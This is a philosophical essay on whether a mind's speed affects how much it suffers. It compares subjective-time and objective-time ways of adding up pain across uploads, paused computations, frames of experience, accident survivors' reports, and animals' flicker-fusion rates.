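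| C: half speed (r = 1/2) | 2 s | 1 s | 10 | 5 |

All three pains feel the same at every moment, so the subject never has evidence of which one she is in. On the subjective-time view, C is as bad as A, and B is twice as bad. That may be correct, but not because A and C are indistinguishable, since A and B are indistinguishable too. Defenders of the view need something that A shares with C but not with B. The obvious candidate is the process that produces the pain, since C goes through the same steps as A more slowly, while B goes through twice as many. This makes it an argument about identical computation, which Mogensen also rejects.

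### From constant pain to a whole life

Simone's life, unlike the constant pain, changes from moment to moment. If no two moments of it feel exactly alike, the only pairing that passes the test matches each moment with the moment in the replay that has the same content. We can find this pairing without deciding how to measure time, just as we can match page 50 in two copies of a novel without knowing how fast anyone reads. So Mogensen's charge that the pairing begs the question is weaker for a life like Simone's than it first appears.

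A commenter on *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* pointed out that the numbers between 0 and 1 can be paired one-to-one with the numbers between 0 and 2, but nobody concludes that the two ranges are the same length. The commenter suggested that the test may seem plausible only because we make a similar mistake about moments. Mogensen replied that his test is stricter, because the subject must also be unable to tell the paired moments apart. That is true, but this extra condition rules out pairings only when the content of the experience changes. It has no effect in the case of constant pain, where any moment could be paired with any other.

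We can write down what the pairing leaves open. Let i(t) be the intensity of Simone's pain at moment t of her life, and let f(t) be the moment of the replay that has the same content. The replay's suffering by objective time is then

∫ i(t) · f′(t) dt

where f′(t) is the slope of the pairing, meaning how many seconds the replay spends on each second of Simone's life. For the one-hour replay, the slope is about 1/700,000. For Mogensen's two-second pain, compared with the one-second pain, it is 2. Everyone except the most radical sceptic agrees that the slope counts in the second case. Defenders of the subjective-time view say that it doesn't count in the first, and knowing which moments match won't tell us whether they are right.

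Applying step 2 only to lives that change isn't enough, because a changing life can contain a stretch that doesn't change. Suppose Simone has an operation under a drug that blocks movement and memory but not pain. She is in constant agony and can remember only the last few milliseconds. The operation takes a minute in one version of her life and an hour in another, and she can't tell afterwards which it was. Her brain runs at normal speed in both. If we pair the moments of the two lives by stretching the minute over the hour, she can never tell paired moments apart. Step 2 then implies that the two lives contain equal suffering, although the hour is 60 times as bad as the minute by either measure of time.

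Kalish uses a similar operation to show that forgetting a pain doesn't undo it. Few patients would be comforted to learn that they would be awake and in agony during surgery but remember nothing.

A defender could restrict step 2 further, to lives in which no two moments feel alike. Human lives may well meet this condition, since people notice and remember things all the time. But the defender would then need to explain why matching moments guarantee equal suffering in those lives and not in others. An hour of agony is worse than a minute of it, but small changes in what the patient notices don't seem to be the reason.

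The counterexample assumes that experience is continuous. If one second of pain instead consisted of ten separate experiences, and two seconds of twenty, the experiences could not be paired one to one, and the two pains would no longer pass the test. Simone's replays would still pass because each has the same number of experiences. Another commenter on Mogensen's summary suggested that digital minds might work this way. Mogensen answered that the same computation, and the experiences it produces, could still be spread over more or less time, depending on the clock rate. We would again have to ask whether the extra time makes the experiences worse.

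This objection applies to only one argument for equal suffering, and the replays may contain equal suffering anyway. Mogensen's reply about the two identical brains is similarly limited. He argues that the usual reasons for thinking their experiences equal in value are bad, but he offers no positive argument that they differ.

### Value in a life and value for someone

Kalish agrees that we can't justify the subjective-time view by inspecting the moments of a life one at a time, or by asking afterwards how long it seemed. *The Subject in Subjective Time* looks for a justification in what makes well-being valuable, and distinguishes two views.

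On the container view, well-being is a quantity of value in the universe, and people are the containers that hold it. An hour-long headache is worse than a five-minute one because it adds more headache to the universe. This view fits naturally with adding up value over clock time. On the subject view, morality starts with the individuals who matter, and well-being is valuable because it is good for one of them. To assess a pain, we therefore have to ask how much of it happens to the subject.

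Kalish expresses the difference with two sums, where E(t) is the value of the experience at clock time t:

container view: ∫ E(t) dt

subject view: ∫ E(t) · T′(t) dt

T stands for how far the subject has progressed, and T′(t) for the rate of progress at time t. Kalish measures progress by the mental processes that take in experience. Speeding up only someone's other thoughts would make her mind seem to race, while speeding up these processes too would make the world seem to move in slow motion. When a whole mind runs r times faster, T′ equals r, and the second sum is the same as the sum over subjective time. In Lee's faster hour, the pain is no worse at any moment than in the ordinary hour, but the subject goes through twice as much mental life while in pain.

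This gives the subjective-time view an explanation it lacked in the case of the three constant pains. If the processes that take in the pain keep running, the subject progresses twice as far in B as in A or C, even though she can't tell. So B can be twice as bad even if its moments feel the same as those in A and C.

It is unclear why those processes should count as the subject. When Kalish proposed the idea to Mogensen, Mogensen replied that it isn't obvious we should identify with our thoughts rather than our feelings. Kalish accepts that this objection has force. A being with feelings but no thoughts might matter, while a machine that thinks but feels nothing seems to lack what matters. If the subject is the stream of feeling itself, there may be no second stream to measure its speed against.

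Mogensen's one-second mind is also a problem for Kalish. It feels a constant pain and does almost nothing else, so it is hard to say what makes T increase. If nothing does, T′ is zero, and even a year of its pain would count as zero. Kalish lists unchanging mental states of different lengths among the possible counterexamples that the thesis leaves open.

The subject view also requires that subjects exist, and Kalish doubts that personal identity is a deep fact about the world. An earlier outline of the thesis, *Draft Amnesty Week Response to Mogenson on Subjective Time*, answers that a lasting self isn't necessary. Whenever a stimulus reaches a brain, we can identify the processes that respond to it and treat those as the subject. Another worry is that a theory which first decides who counts can present prejudice as philosophy. On the container view, we avoid this by looking for the pain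 itself, wherever it occurs.

Kalish's second argument is about how we measure what happens in a brain. If a brain runs at half speed, the same number of neurons fire and it processes the same amount of hormone, over twice the time. Although each molecule took twice as long, we don't say that the brain processed twice as much hormone. Kalish suggests measuring experience in the same way, like liquid flowing through a pipe. The intensity of a pain would correspond to the kind of liquid, and the speed of the mind would determine how much of it flows past each second.

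But other physical quantities grow with clock time. A lamp that shines steadily for two hours gives out twice as much light as an equally bright lamp that shines for one, however slowly the people underneath are moving. Kalish gives a reason why experience could add up like the hormone, but doesn't rule out that it adds up like the light.

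## Whether the same computation means the same suffering

Simone's replays all carry out the same computation, as well as feeling alike. This suggests a second argument for the subjective-time view, one that doesn't require comparing lives from the inside. A computation is a sequence of steps, and its definition doesn't fix how long each step lasts. If a mind is a computation, how much it suffers should depend on the steps and not on how long they take.

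Mogensen states the argument in terms of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols according to a table of rules. Each configuration of the machine determines the next. The model does not represent how long the machine stays in a configuration or how long it takes to move to the next one. Two computers that go through the same configurations therefore perform the same computation, even if one takes an hour and the other takes 80 years.

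In 2012, Pablo Stafforini defended a similar view in the thread that Tomasik started on Felicifia, a forum about utilitarianism. He argued that a faster computer runs the same program, so the run contains the same total pain, with more of it in each physical second. Tomasik agreed that if an algorithm for happiness takes 20 steps, running those steps matters equally at any speed.

### What the argument counts

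For a brain emulation, we can write the two ways of counting as sums over the program's steps. Let i be the intensity of the pain during a step, τ the clock time the step takes, and Δ the amount of brain time it stands for:

suffering by objective time = Σ i · τ

suffering by computation = Σ i · Δ

Doubling the speed halves τ but leaves Δ unchanged. Since r = Δ / τ, the second sum is the same as the earlier sum over subjective time.

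Counting every step equally would give a different answer. An emulation that advances 0.1 milliseconds per step takes ten times as many steps as one that advances 1 millisecond per step, so the finer simulation of a toothache would contain ten times as much pain. Tomasik's 20 steps avoid this problem because he compares runs of a single algorithm.

The argument therefore needs a standard for when two computations are the same. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* gives the example of bubble sort and merge sort, two methods that produce the same sorted list through different steps. They are the same computation if only inputs and outputs matter, but not if the method matters too. We can leave this open for Simone's replays because the same program runs each time. The choice of standard matters much more when we compare a person with a digital mind of a different design.

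Another Felicifia member, DanielLC, asked whether parallel computations should count as well as serial ones, and thought that a brain with twice as many neurons would generate twice the utility. Tomasik answered that extra parallel computation counts only if it enhances conscious feelings, which presumably involve a small part of the brain's processing. By the same reasoning, speeding up only the unconscious parts of a mind would not multiply its pain.

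### Models that leave out time

Mogensen replies that the argument relies on a well-known limitation of Turing machines. In 1995, Tim van Gelder and Robert Port objected to computational theories of mind, arguing that thinking happens in real time, so a full account must describe how it unfolds over time. Defenders answered that researchers can add assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each operation. Experience also unfolds in time, so Mogensen thinks we should presume that a model without time is incomplete, rather than treat the omission as evidence that timing doesn't matter to experience.

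This is a good reply to anyone who infers from duration's absence in the model that it doesn't matter. But it doesn't show that duration affects how bad a pain is. To explain a person's reaction time, a neuroscientist needs to know how long a nerve signal takes, but that duration could still be irrelevant to the person's welfare.

A controversial theory from Ian Phillips would give duration a larger role. It holds that an experience that represents a property of time must have that property itself. On a strict reading, an experience of a one-second tone must last one second. An emulation at r = 1,000 would go through the matching activity in a millisecond, so it couldn't have the same experience as the original. Mogensen mentions the theory but doesn't rely on it.

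The commenter who imagined two identical brains, one running twice as fast as the other, was trying to save the argument without relying on claims about computation. You can judge the two brains' experiences equally valuable without believing that minds are Turing machines.

Mogensen replied that the same objection applies, because if we describe the brains as going through the same states in the same order but leave out how long each state lasts, we again have a model without time. The commenter asked what such a model fails to explain about consciousness. Mogensen answered that experience unfolds in time, and accepted that we might doubt whether this matters ethically.

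Adding the missing durations wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides would accept that one brain takes ten seconds and the other takes five, and still disagree about whether the difference makes one pain worse.

The commenter limited the claim to the value of experiences in themselves. If welfare instead consists in getting what you want, running a mind faster doesn't obviously multiply its welfare. If two people want to marry and have children, their wishes may matter equally even if one has twice as much subjective time in the same years.

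### Pauses and very slow clocks

The question about a computation paused for 1,000 years comes from *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (Shiller, 2025), which is about the clusters of graphics processors that run language models. These clusters often interweave the computations for many chats. A language model produces its output in small pieces called tokens, and *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out that an operator could suspend the model between two tokens for any length of time without affecting the output. If minds ran on such systems, pauses could be a normal part of their operation.

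Suppose an emulation at r = 1 has a pain of intensity 5 that lasts ten seconds. An operator stops the program after five seconds and restarts it 1,000 years later.

| What we add up | No pause | 1,000-year pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pain over the steps of the computation | 50 | 50 |
| Pain over the clock time when the program is running | 50 | 50 |
| Pain over all the clock time from start to finish | 50 | About 158 billion |

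The last figure is hard to believe. It implies that if the operator had saved the program's state to a disk and unplugged the computer, the disk would have been in agony for 1,000 years. A defender of the objective-time view would do better to count only the time when the program is running.

This rule is harder to apply to Shiller's other example, a computer whose clock ticks once every millennium. Nobody has stopped the program, but for centuries between steps the machine holds its data unchanged, just as the paused computer does. If the paused computer feels nothing, it is hard to see why this one would feel anything between steps.

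The same reasoning could apply to the tiny waits in an ordinary chip. A simplified chip might take a quarter of a nanosecond to switch and then wait for the next tick. At one gigahertz, each cycle lasts a nanosecond, so if the mind feels nothing during the waits, pain fills a quarter of the time. At two gigahertz, it fills half. Doubling the clock rate then doubles the pain in each physical second, even on the objective-time view.

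This agreement with the subjective-time view holds only for speedups that remove waits. At four gigahertz no waits remain, so running the program any faster would require faster switches or fewer cycles. Either change would reduce the clock time that a given experience fills, which would make the experience less bad on the objective-time view. A thousandfold speedup would have to come mostly from such changes, because raising the clock rate can remove only the waits.

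If the experience instead continues through the waits, the machine with the millennium-long clock cycle might be in pain for centuries while nothing in it changes. We could avoid this by requiring a conscious mind to change state at some minimum rate, but we would need a reason to choose one rate over another.

Pauses are easier to handle if only the computation counts, since no steps happen during them. But then a pain spread over millions of years is exactly as bad as the same pain in ten seconds. This view could also require too little of a computation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* compares a computer running an algorithm with a description of the algorithm on a wall. The description can preserve the order of the steps, but nobody would expect the wall to feel pain. A defender of the view could require each state to cause the next, so that something has to happen, but this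 wouldn't determine how long each step takes.

### Timing as part of the computation

According to another proposal in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, correct timing can be part of what makes a process a particular computation. The idea comes from Ritchie and Klein's *Computing in the nick of time* (2023), a philosophy paper about how to explain what computers and brains do rather than about consciousness.

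Ritchie and Klein's main example is the version of *Pac-Man* for the Atari 2600, a home games console. A television drew one line of the picture every 63.6 microseconds. The console's graphics chip was built to draw backgrounds with matching left and right halves, but the halves stopped matching as players ate the dots. The program therefore had to change the chip's settings partway through each line, just before the television drew the right half. Changing them too early or too late would spoil the picture, even if the program performed the correct operations in the correct order.

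Engineers call this real-time computing. Missing a "hard" deadline means total failure, while a result that misses a "soft" deadline becomes less useful the later it arrives. Ritchie and Klein consider the objection that if timing is part of a computation, cost and appearance might be too. They answer that an ugly, expensive adding machine still adds correctly, whereas a real-time system that misses its deadlines has failed at its task. They suggest treating the brain as a real-time system.

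The proposal's implications for a fast copy of a brain depend on what sets the deadlines. Ritchie and Klein say that the deadlines come from the computer's own hardware and the other systems it works with. If the Atari and the television both ran 1,000 times faster, the television would draw a line every 63.6 nanoseconds and the program would still change the settings on time. Similarly, if we speed up a brain copy together with its virtual body and surroundings, every signal still arrives when the rest of the system needs it. The copy meets all the original's deadlines, so this kind of timing gives us no reason to think that it suffers more or less.

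Suppose that the copy runs at r = 1,000 but controls an ordinary robot body. If the original brain expected to feel the ground a tenth of a second after starting a step, the copy has to wait 100 subjective seconds. It would probably fail to walk, much as a badly timed program fails to play *Pac-Man*. By Ritchie and Klein's standard, the copy no longer performs the original's task.

It doesn't follow that the copy feels less pain. The signals inside it keep their timing relative to each other, and a person who can't coordinate her limbs can still be in severe pain. The delays might confuse or frighten the copy, which would change how intensely it suffers, but we still wouldn't know which kind of time to use.

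A simulator can preserve this internal timing even when its speed varies. If all the processors wait for each other after every step, a signal that takes five milliseconds in the brain still arrives after five simulated milliseconds, whether the computer takes a microsecond or an hour to simulate them.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* treats physical timing as a reason to enrich the idea of computation rather than as an objection to digital minds in general. The neuroscientist Anil Seth is more sceptical, arguing in his essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. A passage quoted in the forum post *only what is alive can be conscious* contrasts biological systems with algorithms, which stay the same whether their steps are a microsecond or a million years apart. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*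 likewise contrasts language models with living brains, whose activity has to keep pace with the physical world.

If consciousness depended on particular physical durations, speed might determine whether a mind suffers at all. A brain copy might be conscious only within some range of speeds, and running it fast enough would end its pain instead of multiplying it. We can't learn much from human brains about where such a range would end, because they all run at similar speeds.

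### Adding up states or measuring time

A commenter on *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* thought that digital minds have separate experiences and proposed adding up states instead of integrating over time. The commenter gave the example of a mind with only two possible states, unconscious and conscious, with welfare values of 0 and 1.

| Run | States | Total |
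| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| Twice as fast | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Half as fast | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 4 |

The commenter doubles the speed by adding neighbouring states together, which keeps the total the same, and halves the speed by repeating each state, which doubles the total. These rules are inconsistent. Doubling the speed of the slowed run by adding neighbours gives 0, 2, 0, 2, so the mind is back at its original speed, but the total is 4 instead of 2.

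A consistent method needs a rule for whether a repeated state counts again. If repeats count, the total grows with clock time, as on the objective-time view; otherwise, it depends only on the steps of the computation. We therefore face the same choice even if a mind consists of separate states.

Mogensen replies that a slower clock spreads the same computation over more time. This reply holds even if time comes in indivisible units, because those units needn't match the units of experience. The commenter took the smallest unit of time to be the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds. A one-nanosecond clock cycle would contain almost 2 × 10^34 Planck times, so counting them would in practice be the same as measuring clock time.

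Another commenter asked what would happen if experiences were instantaneous, with gaps between them. An integral over clock time would then give zero, no matter how many painful experiences there were or how intense. Counting the experiences instead would give twice as much pain for twice as many experiences. Mogensen found the objection interesting and said he would have to think more about it.

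But counting doesn't work for a mind whose experience is continuous. If each unbroken stretch of consciousness counts as one experience, eight hours of pain are no worse than one second. If every instant counts, both contain infinitely many experiences, so the count still doesn't distinguish them. The commenter suggested comparing minds by clock time first and using the count only to break ties, which would give continuous minds infinitely more weight than minds with instantaneous experiences.

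Some researchers think that human experience also comes in discrete frames. A digital mind's program runs in discrete steps, but the voltages in its hardware change continuously, and we don't know which of the two its experience would follow.

### Why relativity doesn't decide between the views

DanielLC also used special relativity to argue for subjective time. Two observers moving relative to each other might disagree about whether a digital mind runs faster or slower than a human brain. If objective time determined how bad the mind's pain was, the total would seem to depend on who was measuring.

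Measuring by the sufferer's own clock, as Mogensen does, avoids this problem. Physicists call the time on that clock proper time. If the sufferer moves at speed v according to an observer whose clock measures t, and c is the speed of light, then

proper time = ∫ √(1 − v²/c²) dt

Suppose an astronaut travelling at about 87% of the speed of light has a pain of intensity 5 for 10 seconds by her watch. The pain lasts 20 seconds by clocks on Earth, but observers there can calculate that her watch advances by only 10. Everyone therefore gets the same total of 50 on the objective-time view.

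Tomasik replied to DanielLC that only subjective time matters, because a slower brain can't do as much in a given time. But the astronaut's r is still 1, so the subjective-time view also gives 50. An upload on the same ship with r = 1,000 would have 10,000 subjective seconds of pain in that time. The two views' estimates for the upload would differ by a factor of 1,000, as they would on Earth.

The commenter who imagined the two identical brains suspected that such a case might be physically possible only through relativity. By Earth's clocks, a brain on Earth could go through the same events twice as fast as an identical brain on the astronaut's ship. But a clock beside each brain would measure the same duration, so the objective-time view would also count their pains as equally bad. The views give different answers only when a mind speeds up relative to the clock beside it.

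## What it is for time to feel long

Everyone has had seconds that felt long, and pain often has this effect. Mogensen cites studies that found it in both patients and laboratory volunteers. If a pain is worse because it feels longer, ordinary experience gives some support to measuring pain by something other than clock time. This might also explain why some philosophers think a minute of intense suffering outweighs a minute of equally intense happiness, since unhappy minutes tend to feel longer than happy ones.

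To judge whether a pain that feels longer is worse, we need to know what that feeling is, and introspection isn't much help. Some psychologists suspect that people who say time flew often felt nothing odd while it was passing, and were only surprised when they looked at a clock. Mogensen therefore takes two theories of felt duration that he finds plausible, one based on the speed of thought and the other on the number of frames in experience. He asks whether a difference in either could make a pain worse.

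Experiments suggest that felt duration can vary independently of judged duration. Mogensen cites work in which people's sense of how fast time was passing was unrelated to their estimates of how long a tone lasted, for tones of up to half a minute, though the two were related over longer periods. *Three forms of temporal disorientation* (2025), which analyses what people wrote about time during the Covid-19 restrictions, reports a similar pattern. Respondents described time passing strangely, and some said it passed both faster and slower than usual, but none mentioned trouble judging durations.

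### What people report after accidents

The most dramatic reports of slowed time come from people who thought they were about to die. In 1892 the geologist Albert Heim described accounts he had collected from climbers who survived falls. Nearly 95% of them experienced great mental quickness, with thoughts running up to a hundred times faster than usual, and a great expansion of time.

Noyes and Kletti questioned survivors of life-threatening accidents more systematically in the 1970s. *Time slows down during accidents* (Arstila, 2012) gives the results of their two surveys.

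| | 1976 survey | 1977 survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 85 | 101 |
| Reported that time slowed down | 75% | 72% |
| Reported faster thoughts | 68% | 61% |
| Time slowed, among those who expected to die | 80% of 59 | 78% of 59 |
| Time slowed, among the others | 65% of 26 | 63% of 42 |

Survivors often connected the slowing of time with the speed of their thoughts. *Perceiving the Passing of Time* (Phillips, 2013) quotes one survivor from these interviews whose thoughts were so fast that "my movements, in relation to them, seemed extremely slow". A Vietnam War pilot whose jet's nose wheel collapsed during launch remembered, in about three seconds, more than a dozen actions he needed to take.

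In Scientific American's *Why Time ‘Slows’ When You’re in Danger*, Steve Taylor describes a poll covering 280 such experiences. About 87% of participants thought the slowing was real and happened at the time, and less than 3% thought it was an illusion. But a vivid false memory would also seem real, so we can't infer from their confidence whether time felt slow during the accident or only when they looked back.

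### Measuring perception during a fall

Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007), in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, dropped people from a tower to test whether fear slows time as a slow-motion film does. They reasoned that if it does, frightened people should be able to see things that are normally too quick for them.

Their test relied on the fact that we usually see two images as one when they reach the eye within about 80 milliseconds of each other. If a display alternates slowly between a digit and its negative, we can read the digit, but above a certain speed the two merge into a blank field. Stetson and colleagues built a display like this to be worn on the forearm. They first found the speed at which each participant could no longer read the numbers, then made the display slightly faster by shortening the period of alternation by 6 milliseconds.

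Participants then fell backwards 31 metres into a net, which took 2.49 seconds, while trying to read a two-digit number. If their perception had sped up by 36%, they should have read about 79% of the digits correctly. They did much worse, and no better than a control group that stayed on the ground.

The 36% comes from a separate measurement with seven participants. After watching someone else fall, they imagined falling themselves and timed the imagined fall with a stopwatch, averaging 2.17 seconds. After their own fall, they timed it from memory and averaged 2.96 seconds, 36% longer. Stetson and colleagues suggest that people form richer memories when afraid and later take that richness to mean the event lasted longer. If so, the fall may not have felt slow as it happened.

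Arstila doubts that the experiment tested the right thing. The participants had time to put on a harness, ride up the tower and wait, whereas accidents are sudden. He complains that Stetson and colleagues don't report asking them directly whether time slowed down, although they do mention participants saying that the fall seemed to take a very long time. A good part of the 36% may also have nothing to do with fear, since people tend to underestimate how long a task will take before they do it. This would fit the estimates, which were about 13% too short at first and about 19% too long later.

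He also argues that flicker tests measure an early stage of vision, while the slowing that survivors describe affects everything they perceive. And richer memories don't explain why people remember thinking faster, or how some used those thoughts to save their lives. The pilot, for example, had to take his dozen actions within the three seconds.

Other studies of fear mostly measure judged duration, and their effects are far smaller than a hundredfold. In an experiment Phillips mentions, people asked to say when five seconds had passed did so after 3.37 seconds while moving towards a precipice and after 4.22 seconds while moving away from it. *The mind's clock in sport*, a 2026 review, reports that novice skydivers who felt more fear judged their jump to have lasted longer, while those who felt more excitement judged it shorter. The evidence is mixed, however, and a 2020 study is titled *Anxiety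 makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect*.

### The speed of thought

*Slow time perception can be learned* (Buckley, 2014) lists four possible explanations of why time can seem to slow. Under extreme stress, the senses may record more, the brain may sample more of what they record, the brain may process it faster, or memory may store it more densely. Arstila and Phillips both reject the sensory and memory explanations and favour faster processing.

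Arstila thinks the likely cause is a small region of the brain called the locus coeruleus. It responds to alarming events within 100 to 150 milliseconds by releasing norepinephrine, a chemical that speeds up decisions and shifts of attention. This would make someone think faster, but to feel faster she would also need a sense of what is normal. If she can usually shift her attention twice while a car crosses a junction, but now shifts it ten times, the car will seem slow.

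Phillips thinks the awareness is more direct. We experience how long outside events take relative to the thoughts, memories and imaginings that accompany them. His example is a climber who falls for one second and feels that it took ten. Phillips denies that she perceives ten seconds, because a ten-second experience of falling would have to continue for nine seconds after she hit the ground. In his view, her experience lasts one second, but the fall feels long compared with her thoughts because she has far more of them than usual.

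### Whether faster thought makes pain worse

Mogensen thinks a five-second pain of constant intensity is no worse if your thoughts race so fast that the five seconds feel like minutes. The speed of your thoughts and memories relative to outside events doesn't seem like it could matter in its own right to how bad a pain is. He suspects people would care about this speed only because someone had told them that it is what felt duration is.

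Racing thoughts could still make a pain worse indirectly. People suffer more when they attend to a pain, expect it to grow, or imagine the worst, and they might do all of these more when their thoughts speed up. But this would make the pain more intense, and Mogensen holds intensity fixed.

One objection is that describing pain in terms of neurons also leaves us indifferent, yet we don't conclude that pain is unimportant. Mogensen replies that it is controversial whether pain is just neural activity. He adds that the theory of felt duration describes it in terms of things we know from experience, such as thoughts and perceptions. We know what it is like for our thoughts to race, so if we don't care whether they do, it isn't because the description is unfamiliar.

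In reply, Kalish suspects in *The Subject in Subjective Time* that our imagination misleads us here, and compares this to a well-known mistake about probability. People thought it more likely that Ronald Reagan would support aid to unwed mothers and cut support for local governments than that he would support the aid at all, although the second possibility includes the first. The extra detail made the story easier to believe. Similarly, when asked to imagine all our thoughts speeding up, we picture ordinary racing thoughts and forget to include the processes by which we perceive the world. Kalish finds it much harder to believe that speeding up those processes too would make no difference.

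Kalish is probably right that we picture the wrong case. But this reply means giving up the theory Mogensen was criticising, in which thoughts speed up while perception stays the same. It supports only the view that the speed of the whole process matters, or at least the speed of the part that perceives, and that view needs the argument about subjects that Kalish gives elsewhere.

The upload with the camera shows how these ideas differ. Suppose it runs at r = 1,000 and has a toothache in a virtual world that keeps pace with it. When it switches to the camera, the events it perceives slow down a thousandfold relative to its thoughts. It would be odd to say that this made the pain a thousand times worse. The case supports Mogensen's claim about the ratio of thoughts to outside events, but it doesn't test whether r affects suffering, because r was 1,000 both before and after the switch.

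Mogensen compares different minds by the amount of thought that normally goes on in each clock second. By that measure, the upload has a thousand times as much as a person, with or without the camera. But he and others, including Lee, doubt that thought comes in natural units. Comparing the amount of thought in a bee and a person could be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. This problem doesn't arise for an upload and its original, because they have the same thoughts, so we only have to compare how quickly they have them.

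### Experience in frames

The other theory treats experience as a series of frames, like a film. The biologist Karl Ernst von Baer proposed in the 1860s that the rate of these frames gives us our basic measure of time. In a modern version by the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme, experience comes in short chunks called quanta. Each quantum feels as if it lasts one unit of time, so an event feels longer the more quanta it contains.

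Merino-Rajme (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes the mind as a clock whose ticks are these quanta. She wants to explain, among other puzzles, how a good party can feel short as a whole when the events in it didn't. She rejects the explanation that we add up only the events we remember, because we would have forgotten just as many at a dull party, which would have felt much longer.

Several experiments suggest that vision works in frames. In films, wheels can seem to spin backwards because each frame shows them just short of a full turn from the last. Mogensen notes that people can also see this illusion directly, in steady light, as if vision worked in snapshots too.

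He also describes a 2020 experiment by Herzog and colleagues, who showed people a stream of vertical lines with small sideways offsets. Two offsets in opposite directions cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other, and people saw neither. The researchers then used three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. The first two cancelled and the third was unaffected, although it came only 160 milliseconds after the second. If the brain continuously combined everything from the last 450 milliseconds, the second and third should have interacted. The result makes sense if the brain processes one block of about 450 milliseconds and then starts another.

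Other researchers link frames to the alpha rhythm, a wave of brain activity that repeats 8 to 12 times a second. When Mioni and colleagues used weak electric currents to change the speed of this rhythm, people judged durations to be longer when it sped up and shorter when it slowed down. A minute of experience would contain 480 to 720 frames if each lasted one alpha cycle, but only about 133 if each lasted 450 milliseconds, as in the other proposal.

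In 2018, White reviewed the evidence that experience comes in frames and found it unpersuasive. Kalish doubts that sight, hearing and touch would all refresh at the same moments, and knows of no part of the brain that blinks on and off as the theory seems to require. Arstila suggests that if we received more frames but couldn't think any faster, we would struggle to keep up, and time would seem to speed up, not slow down, as if we were watching an action film with very quick cuts.

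Kalish's main objection is that the number of frames can't set the speed of experience. If your frame rate doubled during a conversation while the rest of your brain ran as usual, you still couldn't hear words before they were spoken, so the extra frames could only show the same conversation in finer detail. Frame rate would track subjective time only if the brain's processing sped up with it.

### Whether more frames mean more pain

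If experience comes in frames, suffering could be measured by counting frames of pain, so a minute with twice as many would contain twice as much suffering. Mogensen objects that continuous minds also seem possible, and they would have no frames to count.

Counting experiences can't distinguish a continuous mind's long pains from its short ones, and it gives no believable answer when we compare that mind with a person who has ten frames a second. If the continuous mind has no separate experiences, its pain counts for nothing. If it has one at every instant, a single second of its pain outweighs everything that humans have ever suffered. If each unbroken stretch is one experience, a whole day of its agony equals a tenth of a second of the person's. Someone who thinks that frames matter therefore has to explain why dividing a pain into more of them makes it worse.

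Mogensen considers an explanation based on detail. Some philosophers think the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity, so a moment at intensity 8 is more than twice as bad as one at intensity 4. Suppose badness is the square of intensity, and a pain alternates evenly between 2 and 8. A mind with short frames feels both levels, and the average badness is (4 + 64) / 2 = 34. A mind with longer frames might blur them into a steady 5, with a badness of 25, in which case the first mind suffers 36% more from the same injury.

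But nobody knows whether longer frames average pain in this way. Even if they do, shorter frames wouldn't make a constant pain worse, and once frames are short enough to capture every change in a pain, shortening them further would make no difference. So the explanation wouldn't justify multiplying suffering by speed in every case.

### Gaps between the frames

Mogensen's other explanation assumes that we are unconscious between frames. A pain that seems continuous would be a series of short bursts separated by gaps too brief to notice. If frames came faster while each burst stayed the same length, the gaps would shrink and pain would fill more of each second.

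Let x be the length of each burst and y the length of each gap. Pain normally fills x out of every x + y milliseconds. The worst that more frames can do is close the gaps completely, so

largest possible multiplier = (x + y) / x = 1 + y/x

If bursts and gaps each last 50 milliseconds, the limit is 2. Kalish makes the same point about a minute of pain, which could count for at most two ordinary minutes, however fast the frames came.

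| | Burst | Gap | Bursts per second | Pain in each clock second | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 50 ms | 50 ms | 10 | 0.5 s | 1 |
| More bursts of the same length | 50 ms | 16.7 ms | 15 | 0.75 s | 1.5 |
| No gaps left | 50 ms | 0 ms | 20 | 1 s | 2 |
| Bursts and gaps both ten times shorter | 5 ms | 5 ms | 100 | 0.5 s | 1 |

For speed to make pain a million times worse, the gaps between bursts at normal speed would have to be almost a million times as long as the bursts. With bursts of 50 milliseconds, each gap would last nearly 14 hours, and someone in constant pain would feel it for about a twentieth of a second per waking day. If we instead keep ten bursts a second, each burst could last only a ten-millionth of a second. Nobody has measured x or y, but these values seem implausible.

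The limit disappears if bursts are instantaneous, since any number of them could fit into a second. Kalish thinks instantaneous bursts are unlikely. If sights, sounds and pains each came in separate instants, they would almost never occur together, yet we seem to experience them together all the time.

We also have little reason to believe that there are gaps between conscious moments. Mogensen points out that the results Herzog and colleagues treat as showing gaps suggest only that the content of experience changes in jumps. A liquid crystal screen also changes in jumps, but without gaps, because it holds each picture until the next one arrives. We also don't know that bursts would stay the same length as they became more frequent. If they shrank along with the gaps, as in the table's last row, the amount of pain per second wouldn't change.

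Even if the gap model is correct, it doesn't support the subjective-time view. In this model, more frames make the pain worse because more clock time contains pain. Someone who measures suffering by objective time can accept the model and leave the gaps out of the count.

### What animals can show

Animals provide some evidence about minds that may normally run at different speeds. Researchers often use the critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady. An animal with a higher rate can tell apart events that are closer together in time, which might mean that it has more frames per second.

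| Animal | Flicker-fusion frequency | Compared with humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leatherback turtle | 15 Hz | 0.25 times |
| Human | About 60 Hz | 1 |
| Pied flycatcher, a small bird | 146 Hz | 2.4 times |
| Honeybees, dragonflies and flies | 200 to 350 Hz | 3.3 to 5.8 times |

Some animals also react very quickly. An assassin fly takes 6 to 9 milliseconds to process an image and prepare a response, while the light-sensitive cells in a human eye take 30 to 60 milliseconds to start signalling to the brain. The fly's hunts last about a quarter of a second, too fast for us to follow without slow-motion film.

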